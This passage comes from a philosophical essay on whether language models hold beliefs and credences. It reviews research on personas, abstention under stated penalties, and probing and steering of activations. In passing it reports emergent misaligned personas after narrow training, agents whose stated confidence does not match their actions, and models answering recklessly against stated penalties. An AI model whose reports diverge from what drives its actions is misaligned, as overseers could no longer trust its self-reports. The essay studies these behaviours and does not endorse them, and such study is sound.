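They also consider personas, by which they mean stable patterns of behaviour that an observer can recognize again and interpret as a character with beliefs and values. One is the helpful assistant that developers train, and another is a malicious persona that can emerge from very narrow training. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes a folder's contents. The model then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

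If the persona changes during a conversation, the believer could change too. Alternatively, one persona could be a single believer across every conversation in which it appears. That believer could hold contradictory beliefs at once, for instance if two users gave it credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this much stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. They leave open whether the believer is the conversation, the persona within it, or the persona across conversations.

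In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) hold that there is literally no believer. On their view, which mainly concerns models not yet trained to be assistants, the system plays characters that can appear to have beliefs although the system has none. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. A person would choose an object at the start, but the model can just keep its answers consistent with each other. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

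The agent's 90% may be similar. Before it was asked, the agent may have had no definite credence, only a range of figures it might give, and the session that makes the decision may produce a different one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could commit itself to an object by writing it in hidden notes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could commit them to a credence in much the same way.

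### Branching from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder, who had already used a single latent belief to predict a model's answers, measured how much this reasoning matters in Gemma 3 12B and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. They used 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, for example about how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf. The prompt for this reasoning didn't ask for a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each passage, restarting from the end of the passage each time. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain.

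For a given case, about half of the variance in the answers came from which passage of reasoning the model had written, and the rest was variation among answers that followed the same passage. Suppose the coding agent's figures for one folder have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points after any given passage, and the averages for different passages also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two sessions' figures then has a standard deviation of about 14 points if they follow the same passage and 20 points if they follow different ones.

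In a second experiment, the models wrote 20 passages per case and answered all 16 of the study's questions after each. Smolin and Wilder again used the reports and the decisions to predict each other. The predictions were usually better, and sometimes much better, when the reports and decisions followed the same passage. Answers that followed a different passage generally still helped, as one would expect if training gives a model similar beliefs across passages. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to attribute different beliefs to different conversations.

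This doesn't settle whether the conversation is the believer. Two people who read the same persuasive notes about a folder will probably give more similar estimates than two people who read different notes, but they are still two people. The passages might have influenced another model in much the same way, which one could test by giving Gemma's reasoning to DeepSeek and comparing its effect on the two models.

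Branching the session avoids the problem of asking first. The developer could let the agent inspect a folder, copy the session, then ask one copy for a probability and the other whether to delete the folder. Both copies would start with the same evidence and reasoning, and the one deciding wouldn't have seen the other's figure. Okcu and colleagues found in their grid worlds that a model's preferred action can change as it reasons, so the copies could still diverge if they reason further.

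### Beliefs within a role

Asking a model to play someone else doesn't necessarily give it that person's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The researchers put a false claim that the character would have accepted into the model's side of a conversation, then said that many experts disagreed and asked the model whether it was sure. Llama 3.3 70B defended such claims 14.2% of the time after training on 300 examples of the character's answers. After more intensive training, which included descriptions of the character's outlook and introspection in the character's voice, it defended them 62.3% of the time.

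Internal measurements of whether the network represents a claim as true also changed little under ordinary role play. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a sign that many roles are shallow, with the assistant persona still underneath. On that reading, a model that denies knowing about DNA while playing Darwin is one believer pretending. But they cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representation of truth can depend on its persona, so some roles may go deeper.

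*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' opinions about people with the models' behaviour when playing those people. It used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and sends any part of it to another. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Each model first predicted how traits such as age, education or openness would affect people's trust or the amount they sent. It then took the first player's role as 50 different people.

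For each trait, the researchers ranked the groups once by the model's prediction and once by how much its characters sent. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The table gives the median correlation over nine traits.

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without seeing the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
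| Trust, after seeing the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, after seeing the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game didn't make the models' predictions more consistent with their behaviour. The results varied widely by trait. All three models got the order right for openness with every form of the question, but the correlation for education was always negative. When predicting dollar amounts, the models greatly exaggerated how much openness would matter. These correlations are rough because some traits have very few groups. US citizenship has only two, so its correlation has to be 1 or −1.

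The models chose the transfers in character, but they made the predictions out of character and about people in general. A novelist who thinks older people are generous can write about one stingy old man without contradicting that opinion. But if all of the novelist's old men are stingy, readers might start to doubt that the novelist really holds it. The study's results are closer to the second case because they are averages over many characters, so they count against the idea that a model's general opinions guide the characters it plays.

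In a closer comparison, the forecast and the choice concerned the same character. The models predicted what they would send as that character over six rounds, to a partner who returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 each round if they had it. The predictions were generally less accurate for later rounds, although Llama 3.1 8B was an exception when the partner returned $3 or $5. The two tasks still differed, because the models saw only a summary of the game when forecasting but made their choices round by round when playing.

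Mannekote and colleagues also gave the models their own earlier opinions to read before playing. When the models read the opinions about trust they had given after seeing the rules, the correlation between opinions and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. So reading an earlier report can make a model look more consistent, as researchers who separate the questions fear, but it doesn't always. The models also followed altered opinions poorly. When the researchers changed the rankings slightly, the correlation between the new rankings and the models' behaviour was 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. All three models are now old, and models that reason at length may do better.

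### Which mismatches are inconsistencies

Whether a mismatch involves one believer depends on where the report and the decision came from.

| Source of the report and the decision | If the believer is the model | If it is the conversation | If it is the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, both as the assistant | One | One | One |
| Two conversations, both as the assistant | One | Two | One or two, depending on whether a persona persists across conversations |
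| One conversation, before and after a real change of persona | One | One | Two |
| Two conversations, with a different persona in each | One | Two | Two |

In the original folder case, the developer asked for the probability and the deletion in the same conversation, and nothing suggests a change of persona. So on all three views, the report and the refusal came from the same believer, if there was a believer at all. The two may still be consistent, because the agent might strongly want to avoid losing files.

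A single mismatch between separate conversations is weak evidence of inconsistency. The model may have reasoned its way to a higher credence in the conversation where it reported 90% than in the one where it refused. If only one conversation included a market price or a warning, even a rational agent could reach different conclusions.

A persistent mismatch is harder to explain by saying that the answer and the action come from different believers. Suppose the agent's reports about a large group of folders average 90% and rarely fall below 80%. All the folders have backups, and deleting a folder is worthwhile at any credence above 80%. If the deciding sessions see the same evidence and form their beliefs in the same way, they should delete nearly all the folders. A few refusals could come from sessions that happened to reach a lower credence, but chance differences between sessions can't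 explain the agent refusing nine times out of ten. Either asking for a decision changes what the agent believes, or its reports don't reflect the credence it acts on, or it is more averse to deletion than the developer assumed. For the same reason, the fact that the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not is more worrying than any single contrary bet.

A developer can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by giving the deciding session the earlier figure, as Sun and colleagues did with GPT-5.5. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same step in its experiments on medical diagnosis. Gemma's results in the Trust Game are a reason to interpret any remaining mismatch cautiously, since a model can read its own opinion and still not act on it.

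## Experiments that change the penalty for a wrong answer

A developer whose agent keeps refusing worthwhile deletions may have misjudged how much weight it gives to losing files. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer. If they then raise the penalty and ask the same questions again, a model with a value-dependent threshold should decline more of them, just as the coding agent should leave more folders alone when there is no backup.

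### Telling the model how it will be scored

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher than its GPT-5-mini under this rule, with 20.6% right compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini also got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer 63.2%.

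*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. The same research team tested this on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A rule that gives 0 for abstaining and deducts 3 points for an error has the same threshold, since 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75.

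The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more whenever the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores. When the penalty for an error was 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question if the instructions omitted the penalty and 0.18 if they included the scoring rule. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models would have scored higher by never answering.

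A model can score that low without disregarding the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the equivalent penalty is 9 points. Suppose a model answers only when its credence is above 0.9, as instructed, but is right in 80% of those cases. It will average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point per answer. It applies the threshold correctly, but its credences are too high. To tell overconfidence from a misplaced threshold, an observer also needs to know how confident the model was.

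### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Jiawei Wang and colleagues describe RiskEval, a test that records both whether a model answers or abstains and how confident it says it is. They tested ten models on questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). A right answer earned 1 point and "ABSTAIN" earned 0. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points.

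Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much over this range of penalties. Confidence should stay stable, because the penalty for an error isn't evidence about whether an answer is right. But a model with stable confidence should abstain more as the penalty rises.

GPT-5-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 0.67 on Humanity's Last Exam. At a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 10/11, or about 0.909. Answering with a confidence of 0.67 would score 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. At a penalty of 100, answering would score −32.33 on average. Across penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choices on this exam agreed with its stated confidence only about 26% of the time.

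The researchers also calculated how each model would have scored if a program had compared its stated confidence with the threshold and decided whether to answer. The table gives results for five of the models on the same exam at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by one plus the penalty, so always abstaining scores 0 and always being wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual score | Score if a program applied the threshold |
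|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano could have avoided nearly all its losses by acting on its stated confidence, but Qwen3-Next's stated confidence was much too high for this to work. Its average was above the threshold for answering at a penalty of 10, so many of its answers at that penalty were reasonable given the confidence it stated.

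The wording of the prompt may partly explain why these ten models barely responded to the penalty. It allowed them to abstain but also told them to "Provide your best answer", which sounds like a request to answer. Adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough made almost no difference, though the revised prompt still asked for a best answer. RiskEval also left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated it as a percentage, which might help explain why their four models did respond. Their models were also mostly more capable.

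*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar test of eleven models, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 on GSM8K, GPQA and a set of medical exam questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 25, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions and right on the rest averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.6 points per question. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no more responsive to the penalty than the others.

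Ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain why the abstention rate changed so little. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to about 0.99. An overconfident model should still decline more questions at the higher penalty, unless its credence is above 0.99 for nearly every answer it gives.

### The effect of one sentence

How often a model abstains can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four small open models, each at three stages of training, using the scoring instructions from Kalai and colleagues. Some prompts included an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

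With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. So someone who saw only the 91% might conclude that these models are very careful about mistakes that carry a high penalty, although they hardly respond to the penalty.

Moon couldn't observe the models' credences directly, and instead checked for patterns inconsistent with any credence. Suppose a model declines to name a film's director at a threshold of 0.5 but names one at 0.9. If it followed the rule both times, its credence in its answer was at most 0.5 the first time and above 0.9 the second. Unless the stated threshold affected its credence, it must have broken the rule at least once. For the same reason, a model that follows the rule can't answer more questions as the threshold rises.

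Without the extra line, the models failed both checks. They abstained 5.5 points *less* at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Across five thresholds, the share of questions with an impossible pattern averaged 13.5% and reached 40.1% for one version of a model. Moon notes that some of these reversals may be noise, and that reading a different threshold might have changed what a model believed.

With the extra line, impossible patterns were much rarer, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. A more charitable explanation for the flat abstention rate is then that the models had credences below 0.5 in nearly all their answers. For one version of OLMo 3, this would apply to 483 of 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, so declining them all wouldn't have been a bad policy.

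But the models seem to have had more information than such a policy would use. Moon showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and looked up the token probabilities of the two possible replies. After Moon adjusted these to match the models' actual accuracy, the probability that the answer was correct was above 0.5 for an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the extra line, the models answered only 7% of the questions at that threshold.

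Moon also supplied the probability, to see whether the models could at least compare it with the threshold. A model saw one of its own answers, read that the answer had, say, an 80% chance of being correct, and chose whether to give it or abstain. It should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule sharply and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the small models averaged 0.037. (Some of them gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the supplied figure, so they may not have fully accepted it.)

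Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 respectively. However, when they had to decide whether to give their own answers without being told a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could at least roughly compare a number with a threshold, but this ability had little effect on when they chose to answer.

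How the payoffs are described seems to matter too. If a model maximizes its score, a reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors should affect it only through the threshold they jointly imply. *I-CALM* (2026) announces such payoffs to models to improve their abstention without retraining. According to Moon's summary, the models responded far more to the reward than to the penalty.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

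If models keep answering because training rewarded answering, different training might change this. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the model learned to decline about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

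Each penalty produced a separate model with its own degree of caution. This resembles the Lockean thesis, with the developer choosing the threshold. A value-dependent threshold would require one model that changes its behaviour when the prompt states a different penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to do this, and its behaviour changed in the right direction, but only weakly.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with rewards that depended on a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 stated in the prompt. In tests at two thresholds not used in training, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a comparison group whose prompts stated the same thresholds but whose rewards ignored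 them. So tying the reward to the threshold didn't make the models any more responsive to it.

The training method may be part of the difficulty. A right answer earned 1 − *t* points, where *t* is the threshold, a wrong one earned −*t*, and abstaining earned 0. Training compared each response with the model's other responses to the same question. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earned 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they earned 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 point in both cases, so unless the model sometimes abstains during training, the comparison carries no information about the threshold. Terven and colleagues point this out but don't claim that it explains their results.

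It worked better to leave the model as it was and train a separate version to judge its answers. A simple program then released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. This is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted for scientists. Compared with using the original model's adjusted estimates, the method raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it still scored slightly worse than never answering.

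Moon also trained an OLMo 3 model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds got the order right, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, this version answered 93% of the questions at 0.75.

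That last result should worry a dispositional theorist. If someone turned down risky bets but accepted nearly all of them when asked to be brief, we would doubt that they had been weighing the risks. The trained model's caution is a real disposition, but it seems to be tied to a particular form of prompt. The same training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 worked better for a Qwen model, which earned a positive score at 0.75, a threshold it hadn't seen in training.

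### Why a model might answer anyway

Suppose GPT-5-mini states a confidence of 0.67 and answers despite a 10-point penalty for a wrong answer. It may be ignoring the penalty, its stated confidence may not be its credence, or it may believe its answer recklessly.

If the model is ignoring the penalty, its credence might be 0.67. The penalty is only a line of text, and the model loses nothing when it answers wrongly. Its training may have given it a strong tendency to produce answers, which in decision-theoretic terms would mean that it values answering more than points. The small models that gave up more points to consult an expert than the answer was worth also seem not to have been maximizing their scores.

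The RiskEval researchers themselves raise the possibility that 0.67 isn't the model's credence. The medical tasks of Yamin and colleagues also suggest that stated probabilities can leave something out. If the model's credence were 0.95, answering at a penalty of 10 would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so the model should answer. But at a penalty of 100, the same credence makes answering worth −4.05 points. To justify answering across the whole range of penalties, the hidden credences would have to be above 0.99, on an exam where GPT-5-mini was wrong more than half the time. A gap between stated probability and credence can explain some of the answers, but I doubt it explains why the penalty made so little difference.

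A reckless believer takes its answer for granted on too little evidence. Ross and Schroeder's account would count it as a believer because it tends to treat the answer as true in its reasoning, even when a large penalty is mentioned. Weatherson's 2005 account would too, because the model prefers answering to abstaining, would keep that preference if it supposed the answer was right, and has a credence of 0.67, which is above 0.5. On the combined view, the model acts recklessly without believing its answer, because 0.67 is hardly a high credence.

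Reckless belief would explain the flat abstention rates quite well, since someone who takes an answer for granted has no reason to care about the penalty for a wrong one. But it is hard to reconcile with a model that gives an answer and, in the same reply, estimates a one-in-three chance that it is wrong. It better fits Qwen3-Next, which was nearly always confident and often wrong. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the simplest explanation is that they didn't take the penalty into account.

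The penalty experiments end with the model's answer, so they can't distinguish a model that guessed in order to have something to say from one that takes its answer for granted. An observer could test for the difference by seeing what else the model does with the answer. For example, if a model has just named a film's director and then has to write a biography of that person, it should be more willing to check the name first if it was guessing than if it took the name for granted.

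### Whether abstaining shows suspended judgement

The extra line in Moon's prompt, which told the models how to phrase their replies, raised abstention by 50 percentage points when there was no scoring rule. It is implausible that this line made the models agnostic about half of the questions, so it is hard to treat "I abstain" as a report of suspended judgement. Weatherson allows beliefs to disappear when the stakes change, but this prompt didn't mention any stakes.

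Even a perfectly rational model can abstain without suspending judgement. If its credence in an answer is 0.95 and the threshold for answering is 0.99, it should abstain. A purist would say that it may still believe the answer, just as Bratman's person may believe the ladder is safe and still check it.

Answering doesn't show that a model has made up its mind, either. Someone with no idea how a coin will land should still call heads or tails if there is no penalty for being wrong. More generally, one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is always at least 50% likely, so abstaining can't improve the expected score at any threshold up to 0.5. Jiang (2026) proves a corresponding result about programs that learn from examples in *Answer or Abstain*.

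GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA show that a model's abstentions can reveal gaps in its knowledge that its answers would hide. When it was free to decline, it declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% of all the questions right, so about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had already been answering, only about six of the 62 or so extra answers per 100 questions were right.

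So GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it couldn't answer. On many of them, it could fairly be said to have suspended judgement, at least in the loose sense of neither believing nor disbelieving any particular answer. It presumably didn't acquire thousands of new beliefs when it was instructed to guess.

Abstention is better evidence of suspended judgement when the model abstains mainly on questions it does badly on, and when this doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. It is still poor evidence of the more demanding attitude that Friedman describes. A researcher could look for that attitude by giving the model a way to find out the answer and seeing whether the model uses it.

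### Why some models do follow stated costs

These results seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder, whose strongest models shifted their thresholds roughly as instructed. One difference is that their models judged probabilities such as whether a patient described in the prompt had kidney disease, while a model in the penalty experiments has to judge whether its own answer is right, which may depend on a half-remembered fact. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 also responded more to the threshold when Moon gave them the probability than when they had to judge their own answers.

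The available choices differ as well. Recommending a test and recommending against it are both ordinary, helpful replies to a question about a patient. Abstaining means not doing what the user asked, and developers train models extensively to do what users ask. A model could weigh the consequences of error well when choosing between two normal options and still be very reluctant to choose "I don't know".

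The studies also tested different models. Smolin and Wilder got their best results from GPT-5.6 Terra, whereas the large commercial models in RiskEval and in the study by Kalai and colleagues date from 2025, and Moon used small open models. GPT-5.5 nearly always chose the action that followed from its reported probability when it had time to reason, which is another reason to expect newer models to do better. But it wasn't deciding whether to withhold its own answers, so it may not have shown the reluctance to abstain that seems to cause much of the trouble.

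A fairer comparison would use the same model and questions and change only the form of the choice. A researcher could ask GPT-5.6 Terra a set of hard factual questions, with the option to abstain and a 10-point penalty for errors. In a separate session, the model would see each of its answers and could accept or decline a bet that wins 1 point if the answer is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. If it declined bets on answers it had been willing to give, its credences and its understanding of the penalty would be sound, and the problem would be a reluctance to abstain. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues that points in this direction. The models they tested made better choices when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

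The folder case shares features with both kinds of experiment. The agent can inspect the folder, and deleting it or leaving it alone are both normal actions for a coding agent, as in Smolin and Wilder's tasks. But nobody states the penalties in points. The agent has to notice for itself whether there is a backup and recognize that this matters. An agent that can apply a stated threshold perfectly might still fail to do that.

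## Evidence from inside the model

If an agent deletes a folder that has no backup, it may not have registered that the backup was missing, or it may have registered this and gone ahead anyway. Researchers often can't tell which from its answers and choices. If they have a copy of the model, they can also examine its activations (the numbers inside the network) and change them to see what happens.

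### Probes and steering

A probe is a small, separate program that takes only a model's activations as input and predicts something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a sentence is true. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on many sentences that they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit the probe to the labels. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare probing to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

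The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a model had only two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the fitted probe was

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2*a*₁ − *a*₂ − 0.5)))

If the sentence "The folder is unused" produces activations of 1.5 and 0.3, the sum in the inner brackets is 2.2 and the probe's output is 0.90. (Real models have thousands of activations for each token at each of many layers.)

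This 0.90 is an estimate of how likely a sentence with these activations is to be labeled "true", which may not be the model's credence. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use those bones to know their own age.

Activation steering helps to test whether a model uses the information. Researchers average the activations from two groups of cases, such as confident and unconfident answers, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this difference, *v*, to the activations *a* in a new case:

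*a*′ = *a* + α*v*

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. In the toy model, lowering *a*₁ by 1 would reduce the probe's output from 0.90 to 0.55. If the agent also became less willing to delete the folder, something along that direction must affect its choice. It might not be confidence, because the two groups of cases could differ in other ways.

### Four standards for an internal belief

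Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for looking inside a model. First, its behaviour is limited evidence, partly because nobody can really pay a model for winning a bet. Second, researchers can inspect and edit every number in the network and rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like. AI agents have weakened the first reason since 2024, but the second still holds.

They propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

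Accuracy requires the state to match the facts on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model does well, and they can't do that if they are mostly false. But on well-settled questions, true sentences tend to share other features, such as being easy to check online or widely believed in the West, and a probe may detect one of those instead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

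Coherence requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident of both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone is too weak a standard, because the claims that are true in a consistent work of fiction are also coherent.

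Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted to sentences about cities also works on sentences about medicines. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement partly on practical grounds, since researchers want to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. They acknowledge some weak evidence that models don't meet it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. A model could track truth in this piecemeal way, and a dispositional theorist would see no reason to deny that it had beliefs.

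The use requirement is that the model rely on the state in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75, to buy to save money. If researchers push its internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, it was probably using that state. Sturgeon and colleagues mention similar, real work by Li and colleagues, who made models more truthful by steering them along a truth direction.

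Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a state could meet all four standards and still be only an acceptance in Bratman's sense, a willingness to treat something as settled when acting, and not a belief. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and have to fit together reasonably well. Friedman and Duede distinguish the two by varying the circumstances, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake.

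By this test, an agent's internal state for "unused" would look like an acceptance if it weakened when somebody removed the backup. Weatherson would disagree, because on his view an agent can gain or lose beliefs as the stakes change. Probes can still be useful despite Friedman and Duede's argument, because a researcher can run the same probe while varying the stakes and the evidence. But the activations don't determine which changes in behaviour would count as signs of belief, so someone has to decide that.

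### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use their confidence when they decide to abstain. The experiment had four phases and used factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen answer. They then used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy more closely.

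The second-phase prompt added abstaining as a fifth option and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Raising its first-phase confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, an effect roughly ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant material. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The first-phase prompt hadn't mentioned abstaining, so GPT-4o can't have adjusted its confidence to fit a decision it had already made.

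The third phase used steering, which requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers switched to Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and on 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, then added this difference to its activations on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

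The effect is large, but confidence may not be its only cause. The researchers chose the two groups of questions using the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of option 5, the abstention option. The resulting direction could therefore include a tendency to choose option 5 regardless of confidence. They calculated that 67% of the steering effect came from a shift in this difference, and only 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the difference was negative. Finding that steering shifted the difference is therefore close to finding that it changed the decision.

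In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it followed the instruction only in part. For a first-phase confidence of *C* per cent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

*T* = 1.80*C* − 97.6

A model that followed the rule exactly would have its tipping point at a threshold equal to its confidence (*T* = *C*). GPT-4o's tipping point was a threshold of about 46% at 80% confidence, and only about 10% at 60% confidence. GPT-4o also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose. The fitted curve implies that at 80% confidence, it would abstain about 18% of the time with a threshold of 0% and 75% with a threshold of 80%.

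This is a much clearer response than RiskEval or Moon found when they varied penalties. The prompt may have helped by stating a percentage and by describing abstaining as asking a more knowledgeable model for advice, which sounds less like a failure to answer. Wording mattered here too, since Gemma given GPT-4o's prompt abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's results show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

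Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The stated confidence correlated only weakly with the token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4), but each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered could partly predict both measures. The researchers conclude that both capture only part of a richer internal state, which would explain why different ways of measuring a model's confidence so often disagree.

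### Stated confidence and commitment

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran asked what a model's stated confidence measures. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain, so that the user would see "I don't know".

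Kumaran scored the ratings by concordance, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit better than whether its answer was right, by an average of 0.16. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

Stated confidence can show a gap like this and still be a credence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half of its answers a credence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and commits only to the first half. Its credences predict its decisions perfectly, with a concordance of 1. They predict the truth much less well, with a concordance of only 0.70, because some of the answers at 0.9 are wrong and most of the answers at 0.6 are right. Any credence that guides action will tend to predict the action better than it predicts the truth.

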